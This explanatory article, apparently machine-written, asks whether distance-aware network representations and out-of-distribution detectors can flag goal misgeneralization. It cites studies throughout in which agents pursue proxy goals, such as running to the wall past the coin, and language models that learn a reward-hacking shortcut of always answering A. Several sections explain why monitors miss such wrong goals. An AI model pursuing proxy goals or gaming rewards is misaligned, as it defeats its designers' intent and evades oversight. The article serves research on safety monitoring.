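# Distance-aware representations as a way to detect goal misgeneralization

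## The problem of wrong goals and the proposal to measure distance

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Most systems that fail outside their training conditions instead stall or act at random. AI safety researchers study goal misgeneralization because it can occur even when the feedback during training is correct, and because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one.

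One proposed safeguard monitors a system's inputs rather than changing its goal. It assumes that wrong goals become apparent in situations unlike the training data, so a system that could measure how unlike they are might stop, or call a person, before it acts. This requires a network whose internal representation of inputs preserves distance, so that very different inputs get very different representations. The idea combines two lines of research that developed separately, one on agents that learn the wrong goal and the other on classifiers that report high confidence about inputs unlike their training data.

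### CoinRun

The usual example of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions in an environment and collects numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase those rewards. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Each level is newly generated, so the agent cannot rely on memorized moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave a reward. After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents mostly ignored it and continued to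 the wall, still coping with the obstacles.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin tends to lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their agent, after 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap of under four percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

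Instead of "get the coin", one training run produced two different wrong goals, one in the agent's policy and one in its critic, a second network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy therefore amounts to "move right", with no special preference for walls. But the critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

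The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralization. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart for language models. They turned mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on a set where the right answer was always option A. On questions with shuffled options, this training lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, from 0.82 to 0.31, not far above guessing, and raised its share of A answers from 0.26 to 0.94. The trained models could often still solve the problems. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a second model, used as a judge, classified about 66% of responses as reasoning to the right answer and then picking the wrong letter. A stricter check, on the final number in the reasoning,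 put the figure at 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut, so it is not an inevitable result of this training.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give is a test on behaviour. Take a trajectory τ, the record of one run through the environment, and compare two explanations of it. On the "agent" explanation, the policy pursues some reward function R. On the "device" explanation, it follows some fixed rule d with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over all its candidates, with a weight η for how plausible each one is beforehand:

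$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. The inequality means that assuming the policy pursues some goal explains its behavior better than assuming it pursues none.

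The researchers checked the definition in a small grid maze. One policy kept heading for the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere; its probability was 0.0674. Both policies fail the task, the first because it has a wrong goal and the second because it has lost its skill. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues show that changing the contrast of the image the agent receives in CoinRun can also cause a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

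The paper that introduced the definition acknowledges that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the sums become intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds that the definition never fixes what counts as low reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer version, in which an agent misgeneralizes when it is optimal for the training objective throughout training but, in new conditions, is optimal for some other objective and does very badly by the original. This version sets no threshold for "very badly" either. It does come with a lemma showing that if two sharply different objectives are indistinguishable in the training situations, and the training method may output any agent that is capable in those situations, then it may output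 one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. Their running example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that took a wrong order, it still followed and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This second failure, one of competence, loses much less reward, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Better planning does not help when the goal is wrong because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out,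 an improved planner with a biased goal plans more competently toward the wrong thing.

All these cases involve a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can still fall well short of the true goal there. They prove that when the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the training method's margin of error, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as nearly optimal. In practice, a small share can be enough to change the outcome. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

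### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the process that generates the training data. For CoinRun, it is the level generator with the coin fixed at the wall. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if that process would never, or hardly ever, produce it. One example is a level with the coin halfway along. Some OOD inputs differ from the training data much more than others. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. An ordinary photograph is far-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, while a pickup truck is near-OOD for a classifier trained only on other kinds of truck. A level with the coin moved is near-OOD because all but a few pixels of the screen look as they did in training.

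The encoder is the part of a network before its output layer, and the features are the vector of numbers the encoder computes for an input. In a CoinRun agent, the encoder turns the screen image into features, and the output layer turns those features into a probability for each possible move.

### Distance awareness

A classifier's confidence in an answer usually depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes are equally likely, and not on how similar the input is to the training data. This is because an ordinary output layer computes its result by multiplying the input's features by learned weights. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs uses a single feature, with cats clustered around −2, dogs around +2, and the boundary at 0. If the log-odds of "dog" equal the feature's value, a typical dog gets a confidence of 88%. An input at +20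 gets more than 99.9999%, although it is far from every dog in the training data. An odd-looking dog near 0 gets about 50%, even if similar dogs were in the training data.

Liu and colleagues define the property that is missing. A model is distance-aware if some summary u of its prediction, such as the entropy or the predictive variance, satisfies

$$u(x)=v\big(d(x,\mathcal{X}_{\rm IND})\big), \qquad d(x,\mathcal{X}_{\rm IND})=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{X}_{\rm IND}}\,d_X(x,x').$$

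Here $\mathcal{X}_{\rm IND}$ is the domain of the training data, $d_X$ is a suitable measure of distance between two inputs, and v is a monotonic function. Reported uncertainty depends only on distance from the training data and increases with it.

The definition averages distance over all the training data, so it can rate an empty region as more familiar than a region full of data. If the training data form three equal, tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10, the empty centre is about 5.8 from every cluster, while a point inside a cluster is on average about 6.7 from the data. The Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues use as the output layer of their own method, SNGP, largely avoids this problem because it responds mainly to nearby training points. The definition also depends on the distance being "suitable". For sentences, Liu and colleagues want $d_X$ to follow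 meaning, not spelling. For CoinRun, a suitable distance would have to count a displaced coin as a large change and a new background as a small one, but the definition doesn't specify how a network should do this.

Liu and colleagues base their argument for distance awareness on the worst case, in which the true labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything, even the most damaging thing possible. The best strategy is then to trust the learned prediction on familiar inputs and spread probability evenly over all classes on unfamiliar ones, which requires some way to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues grant that this is conservative, since "probably a truck" is a better answer for an unfamiliar pickup truck than equal probability for every class. The argument also concerns uncertainty about labels, so the proposal needs separate evidence that it extends to goals.

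### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers most often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing at random would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the unfamiliar ones 3.5 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

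Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more practical measure. It is the share of bad cases the detector catches when its threshold flags only a set share of normal ones. If the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs and catches 60 of 100 bad ones, recall is 60% at a false positive rate of 5%. Setting such a threshold requires only familiar data. For example, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, recorded its scores, and used percentiles of those scores as thresholds.

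AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate can disagree widely. A detector that ranks every unfamiliar input above 90% of the familiar ones and below the remaining 10% has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches nothing at a false positive rate of 5%. Another detector might rank four-fifths of the unfamiliar inputs above all the familiar ones and fail to separate the rest from familiar inputs. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches 81% at the same false positive rate. Detection is harder still when bad inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is bad, a detector with 60% recall at a 5% false positive rate raises about 84 flags for each bad input it catches. In most published tests, the "bad" cases are unfamiliar inputs, which need not be the ones on which a system pursues a wrong goal.

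### The proposal as four links

Watching only for erratic behaviour would miss a misgeneralized goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach particular objects and then offered them pairs of objects in combinations absent from training. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The agents had orderly preferences even in situations where training had not required any, which is a reason to look for unfamiliar inputs instead of erratic behaviour. Trinh and colleagues propose nearly this. They accept that deployment will differ from training, and would have the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a supervisor for help. Shah and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a system keeps several functions that all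 fit the training data and defers to humans when the functions disagree.

The version built on distance works only if four claims are true together, and the sections that follow test each of them.

1. Wrong goals appear far from the training data. If a proxy goal takes over on inputs that look ordinary, distance gives no warning.
2. The network's features register that distance. An encoder can give clearly different inputs nearly the same features, a fault known as feature collapse, and no later step can restore what it has dropped.
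3. A score measures the distance. It has to reduce a long vector of features to one number that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, at a false positive rate that people can live with.
4. A flag arrives early enough to act on. In CoinRun that means before the agent has run past the coin; an alarm at the wall comes too late.

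## Whether wrong goals appear far from the training data

The best argument for expecting wrong goals to appear far from the training data is Liu and colleagues' worst-case reasoning, which relies on a theorem about inputs for which a model has no data.

### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues divide all possible inputs into the domain of the training data and everything outside it. Inside, the model has learned the label probabilities from data. Outside, nothing constrains them. They treat prediction as a game in which the model commits to probabilities p, and an opponent, "nature", then picks the true probabilities p* to make the expected penalty S as large as possible. Nature has to respect the data inside the domain and can do anything outside it. The model's task is to find

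$$\inf_{p}\ \sup_{p^*}\ S(p,p^*).$$

S must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize it. Calibration error, a common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, doesn't qualify, because a model could ignore its inputs, always predict the overall label frequencies and still be perfectly calibrated.

The proof splits S into a part from inside the domain, which the data fix, and a part from outside. Outside, nature chooses separately at every input, so the model can also solve the problem one input at a time. At a single input with K classes, the worst nature can do is to make the true class the one that the model thought least likely. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, the penalty is then

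$$1-2\min_k p_k+\sum_k p_k^2\ \ \ge\ \ 1-\frac{1}{K}.$$

The bound holds because the smallest probability is at most 1/K and the squared probabilities sum to at least 1/K. Only the uniform prediction reaches it. With two classes, a 90/10 prediction can incur a penalty of up to 1.62, while a 50/50 prediction always incurs 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of scores that includes the log score.

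To use this strategy, a model must estimate how likely an input is to lie inside the domain, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this takes a good notion of distance. The theorem requires only a test of membership in the domain, because it prescribes the same uniform prediction at any distance outside it. Distance is a good substitute for that test if answers change gradually from one input to the next, so that data about one input are evidence about its neighbors. But the proof rules out that assumption by letting nature choose every answer outside the domain independently.

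The other assumptions are strong too. One is that nature is adversarial and all the classes differ in meaning. In Liu and colleagues' example, this means a cancer prognosis model always encounters the type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment from the type it predicted. Another is that the two domains don't overlap. Ordinary photographs count as outside the domain for a classifier of handwritten digits, but Liu and colleagues note that some photographs contain numbers.

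An agent can't copy the uniform prediction directly, because moving at random can be dangerous, for example beside a pool of lava. The practical equivalent is to stop or ask for help. With that change, the pessimism arguably suits goals better than labels, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do a lot of damage. But by the same reasoning, the agent should stop wherever the training data don't determine the goal, and some of those places are close to the data.

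### Ambiguity without distance

Training leaves the goal open when it never separates the intended goal from a proxy. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the training objective, Ũ a rival objective, and 𝒮 the set of conditions that occur in training. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U)=\Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S},$$

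where $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ is the set of policies that are optimal for U under condition σ. The rival becomes dangerous if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. Neither definition mentions distance, so the dangerous condition may be right next to the training data.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by an engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. These predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and such code may differ from a training example by a single character. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally ends up imitating the evaluator. That is a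 fault in the feedback rather than goal misgeneralization, but it produces wrong answers on familiar inputs, which a distance monitor would not flag.

Distance and goal can combine in four ways:

| | The system pursues the intended goal | The system pursues a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | A new CoinRun level with the coin at the wall. The monitor is rightly silent. | A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. The monitor is silent and the agent runs past the coin. |
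| Far from the training data | Typewritten digits, for a network that learned from handwriting and still reads them correctly. The monitor raises a false alarm. | A CoinRun level with new artwork throughout and the coin moved, in which the agent still dodges every monster on its way to the wall. The monitor catches it. |

The proposal depends on most wrong goals appearing far from the training data (the bottom right cell), and the example in that cell is hypothetical. The demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues belong in the top right cell, where wrong goals appear close to the training data. In one of them, agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and got a reward only for opening chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. The test mazes were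 close to the training data because they contained the same kinds of object in different proportions.

In experiments, wrong goals tend to appear near the training data partly because experimenters change one thing at a time to isolate the goal. But there is also reason to expect this in general, because goal misgeneralization requires the agent to keep its skills on new inputs. Skills tend to fail as inputs become less like the training data, as they did when Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to teach robust skills. Such training also widens the range of inputs that a monitor would count as familiar.

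The bottom left cell contains false alarms. For example, a monitor trained on normal English conversations would flag harmless ones in Swahili. False alarms waste people's time and try their patience, but they reduce safety only if people start ignoring the monitor.

A distance that counts a moved coin as a large change might be more suitable than the one used in the table. But whoever designs it has to know beforehand that the coin's position matters, and anyone who knows that can vary the position in training instead.

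### How often training separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of coins that were placed randomly. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on levels of the training type, and how often it missed the coin and reached the end on levels with random coins. As a baseline, they calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents whose training coins had all been at the wall at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline, so they were not entirely blind to coins. Goal misgeneralization was already much rarer when 2% of coins were placed randomly, and it became rarer still at larger shares.

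A maze experiment by the same researchers gave a less encouraging result. During training, a mouse agent had to find cheese placed within a region in the upper right of the maze, and the researchers varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though many of their training mazes had cheese outside the corner.

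Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare separating levels can be before training fails. They built three grid worlds, each with one generator for ordinary levels, where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and another for separating levels, where they mostly conflict. In the first world, the cheese is normally in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese is normally on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third again has keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 separating levels.

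Under ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the dish world, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to all environments.

These results are a problem for a distance monitor. Even when 1% of training levels have the cheese away from the corner, the agent still goes to the corner in test levels from the same generator as that 1%. Such test levels are hardly out-of-distribution, and a monitor that compared them with the training data would find close matches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the shift from training to deployment as a change in the share of separating levels, so wrong goals can become common in deployment without any new kind of input.

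The researchers also tested agents on 122 levels of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. Agents succeeded for some positions and failed for others, and they succeeded for more positions as the share of separating levels rose.

The proposed remedy is to search for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible policy's reward and the current policy's reward, and to train on those levels more often. In the corner world, every version of this method worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, which edited levels and used the exact regret, worked in all three worlds at every share above zero. With a poorer estimate of regret, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training in the key world. The search selects levels by how badly the agent does on them, even if they look ordinary.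 This requires a reliable reward for the intended goal, which a monitor in deployment would not have.

### Training history

The experiments by Brown and Young give another reason to doubt that an agent's goal can be inferred from distance. They trained 108 maze agents, 12 on one target object and 96 on one and then another. After the second stage of training, agents still placed some value on the first target's features, even when the second target did not share them. When the two targets shared a color or a shape, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences significantly. Two agents trained on the same two tasks in opposite orders can therefore head for different objects in the same new maze, even though the maze as it appears on the screen is equally far from both agents' training data.

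It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents generally followed shape over color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed color, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young predict which object an agent will choose more reliably with a small model that simulates how its preferences develop during training. A warning system built on that idea would need a record of the training but no measure of distance.

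### Misleading cues in classifiers

In a classifier, the counterpart of a proxy goal is a spurious cue, which correlates with the label in training but is not part of what the label means. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested how such cues affect out-of-distribution detectors. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and controlled how often each bird appeared against its usual background. They then showed the networks land and water scenes without these birds, and unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes.

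With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, a detector based on the network's outputs missed 59.89% of the birdless scenes when background and bird were uncorrelated, and 74.39% when they matched 90% of the time. That increase is not very certain, because the results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs. The shared background was evidently a problem even without the correlation. The correlation had a clearer effect on unrelated images, where the share missed rose from 15–23%, depending on the image set, to 44–57%.

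The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages relative to the data's own spread, did far better on the unrelated images but little better on the birdless scenes. At a 70% match between bird and background, it missed only 0.80% of the unrelated images but 69.35% of the scenes. The networks labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, so the distance score mostly failed on the images where the misleading cue was producing the answer.

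Ming and colleagues found the same gap in a test on hair color, where most of the gray-haired people in the training data were men. The Mahalanobis score missed 78.75% of bald men but only 2.33% of unrelated images. The gap was smaller for colored digits, where the score missed about 15% of the difficult images and a different feature-based score missed only 4%. Spurious cues therefore make detection harder, but still possible. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector designed to withstand unknown spurious correlations and reports better results than earlier methods.

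### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a detector built on a classifier can establish whether an input's features are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but that neither establishes that the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Nothing in the training required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

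To find out how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. They treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses those features. On a difficult set of near-OOD photographs, that error was above 5% even for the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

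Much of the remaining error came from features unrelated to the difference between the two sets. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one image set made detection worse on others. As with the moved coin, a distance can be made sensitive to the difference that matters once somebody knows what it is.

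Li and colleagues also reject the usual Bayesian remedy of measuring uncertainty about the model's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In their demonstration, a Bayesian output layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. For many such inputs, such as scans from a new hospital, they would rather have a model that handles them correctly than one that flags them. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered but recognizable images by more than ten percentage points.

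Detectors built on newer networks still miss many unfamiliar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The best combination, a large DINOv3 network with a variant of the Mahalanobis score, missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

Some of the measured failures come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one very poor result to a benchmark that included a training class among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still presents its finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

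Defenders of OOD detection mostly respond by proposing a different use for it. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* largely defends the detectors and argues that researchers test them on the wrong task. On this view, a detector measures how much support an input has in the training data, which a network needs to predict reliably. The paper recommends using detectors to find subtle changes in the data that lower accuracy without changing its meaning. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, this use cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) likewise used runtime verification to estimate the accuracy of vision systems, with typical errors of 0.01 to 0.1.

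Distance from the training data can warn of lost skill, but it helps less with detecting wrong goals. Reliable behavior requires support in the training data, but such support doesn't guarantee it. For example, a CoinRun level with a moved coin still has plenty of support. The agent gets past the walls, gaps and monsters competently because it has met similar ones many times.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging monitors by the wrong predictions they stop. In its experiments, very good OOD detection scores gave a false impression of safety and failed to identify the best monitor. For goal misgeneralization, that would mean scoring a monitor by whether it catches the runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, however familiar the level looked.

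## How a network's features lose differences between inputs

A distance monitor compares features rather than raw inputs, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar input that has nearly the same features as a familiar one. This problem is called feature collapse, a term from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020).

### What training leaves out

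Training changes the encoder's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data. This strengthens the effect on the features of input properties that help predict the label, but the encoder can drop other properties without increasing the loss. A property that has the same value in every training input can't help, because it doesn't distinguish one training input from another. The encoder can therefore drop it, even though an unusual value of that property is often what makes an input new.

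Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best classifier uses only x₁, so it can compute the same features for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though an x₂ of 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

Whether a monitor should flag that input depends on what x₂ stands for. A value of 1000 matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the network should ignore x₂ if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to decide whether to flag the input.

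Dropping irrelevant properties also helps a network cope with new conditions. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on plain handwritten digits and tested them on colored ones. Forcing the encoder to preserve color made the networks less accurate on the colored digits. In CoinRun, dropping the background artwork should likewise help the agent on levels with new artwork, but dropping the coin's position hides the change that matters. Training a network to reconstruct its inputs does not guarantee that the encoder keeps everything. In toy examples by Charpentier and colleagues, some features irrelevant to the task still collapsed completely.

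A network can have high test accuracy even when its features lose differences between inputs. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks to separate two crescents of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but when the features were plotted in two dimensions, the two classes overlapped heavily in one network and not in the other. The experiment didn't test unfamiliar inputs.

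### A worked example with the wall and the coin

Suppose that a CoinRun screen consists of just two numbers, the agent's distance w from the wall at the end of the level and its distance c from the coin. In training the coin is always at the wall, so w = c. Suppose also that the encoder keeps w but divides c by 100, so its features are (w, 0.01c).

Now move the coin so that it is 2 steps away while the wall is 8 steps away. The nearest training input to (8, 2) is (5, 5), at a distance of

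$$\sqrt{(8-5)^2+(2-5)^2}=\sqrt{18}\approx 4.24.$$

The features of the new input are (8, 0.02), and every training input has features of the form (t, 0.01t). The smallest distance between them is

$$\min_t\sqrt{(8-t)^2+(0.02-0.01t)^2}\approx 0.06.$$

The minimum is at almost exactly t = 8, so the new level looks like an ordinary one in which the coin and the wall are both 8 steps away. A common measure of similarity is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two points. By that measure, the similarity between the new level and its closest match in training is about 0.0001 for the raw inputs and 0.998 for the features.

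Whether 0.06 is small depends on how much the second feature varies for other reasons. Suppose monsters and other details of the screen add random noise to it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the displaced coin shifts the feature by 0.6 standard deviations, and more than half of ordinary levels deviate by at least that much. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the same shift is 60 standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis distance would easily detect it.

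Shrinking a direction therefore makes inputs harder to tell apart only if noise enters afterwards or the direction is shrunk all the way to zero. If all the noise were already in c, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the encoder would shrink it to 0.003 along with the signal, and the coin would be 20 standard deviations from its expected place both before and after. An encoder that returned (w, 0) would give (8, 2) and (8, 8) identical features, and no later calculation could separate them.

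Sensitivity to the coin doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose the encoder returns a single feature, the average of w and c, which depends equally on the coin and the wall. For (8, 2) the average is 5, the same as for the training input (5, 5), so the feature can't distinguish the two. The new level differs from the training levels in w − c, which is zero throughout training and so of no use for the task. An agent may therefore respond to coins, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did slightly, and still have features that don't capture the coin's displacement.

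### How a distance-based output layer can cause collapse

An output layer that measures distance rewards features with a sensible geometry, but it doesn't prevent feature collapse by itself. If the encoder and the output layer train together, the encoder can improve the result by moving the points in feature space. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives this interaction as the reason feature collapse can occur in van Amersfoort and colleagues' own 2020 method. That method gives each class a center in feature space and pulls training inputs toward the center of their class, but without a further constraint it doesn't determine where other inputs land.

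A later paper shows that the training objective can favor collapse directly. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied encoders that train jointly with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a model of functions whose predictive variance grows as an input moves away from the training points, given a suitable kernel, the function that measures the similarity of two points. Training maximizes the probability that the model gives to the N training targets **y**, whose logarithm, up to a constant, is

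$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\tfrac12\log\left|\sigma_f^2K+\sigma_n^2I\right|-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}\left(\sigma_f^2K+\sigma_n^2I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

K is the table of similarities between the features of every pair of training inputs, σ_f sets the overall scale, and σ_n is the noise in the targets. The first term penalizes complexity and the second measures fit to the data.

By an earlier result, the second term always equals −N/2 once training has found the best scale. Further improvement has to come from the first term, which improves as the determinant shrinks. If two training inputs have the same features, two rows of K are identical, so its determinant is zero. By moving features together and reducing the estimated noise, training can bring the determinant arbitrarily close to zero, and log p(**y**) grows without limit. An ordinary Gaussian process can't do this because its inputs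 are fixed. In practice, the encoder's limited capacity keeps the value finite.

The published proof is informal and says little about the targets, which turn out to matter. Take two training inputs whose features have similarity k, and let s² be the noise variance divided by σ_f². If both targets are 1, choosing the best scale leaves, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s^2+k}{1+s^2-k}.$$

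With k = 0 this is zero. With k = 0.99 and s² = 0.01 it is about 2.3, and it keeps rising as k approaches 1 and the noise approaches 0. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign reverses, so the same values of k and s² give about −2.3. The objective therefore rewards merging inputs that share a target and penalizes merging them otherwise.

Unfamiliar inputs don't appear in the formula, so the proof covers only training inputs. But an encoder that flattens a direction to merge training inputs flattens it for every other input too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two clusters of training points in a plane. An unconstrained encoder squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point from a region with no training points landed on one of the clusters.

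They also tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could detect photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They compared two methods that combine an encoder with a Gaussian process. The AUROC for one method was 0.498 without a constraint on the encoder and 0.959 with one, and for the other it was 0.876 without and 0.958 with. Accuracy on familiar photographs differed by only about two percentage points, so it would have given little warning of the difference in detection. However, the constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

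### Dirty-MNIST

The same difficulty affects a well-known demonstration by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They built a training set, Dirty-MNIST, in which half the images were ordinary handwritten digits from MNIST and half were ambiguous digits. They made each ambiguous digit by blending an image-generating network's internal codes for two real digits and decoding the blend into an image, which might look partly like a 3 and partly like an 8. For unfamiliar images, they used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

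A detector that relies on the uncertainty of the network's output cannot reliably separate the ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images, because a digit that could be a 3 or an 8 gives an uncertain output even though it is familiar. Such a detector had an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84 for all three networks in the study. Mukhoti and colleagues then tried using feature density instead. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's training features and flagged images whose features had low density under the combined distribution.

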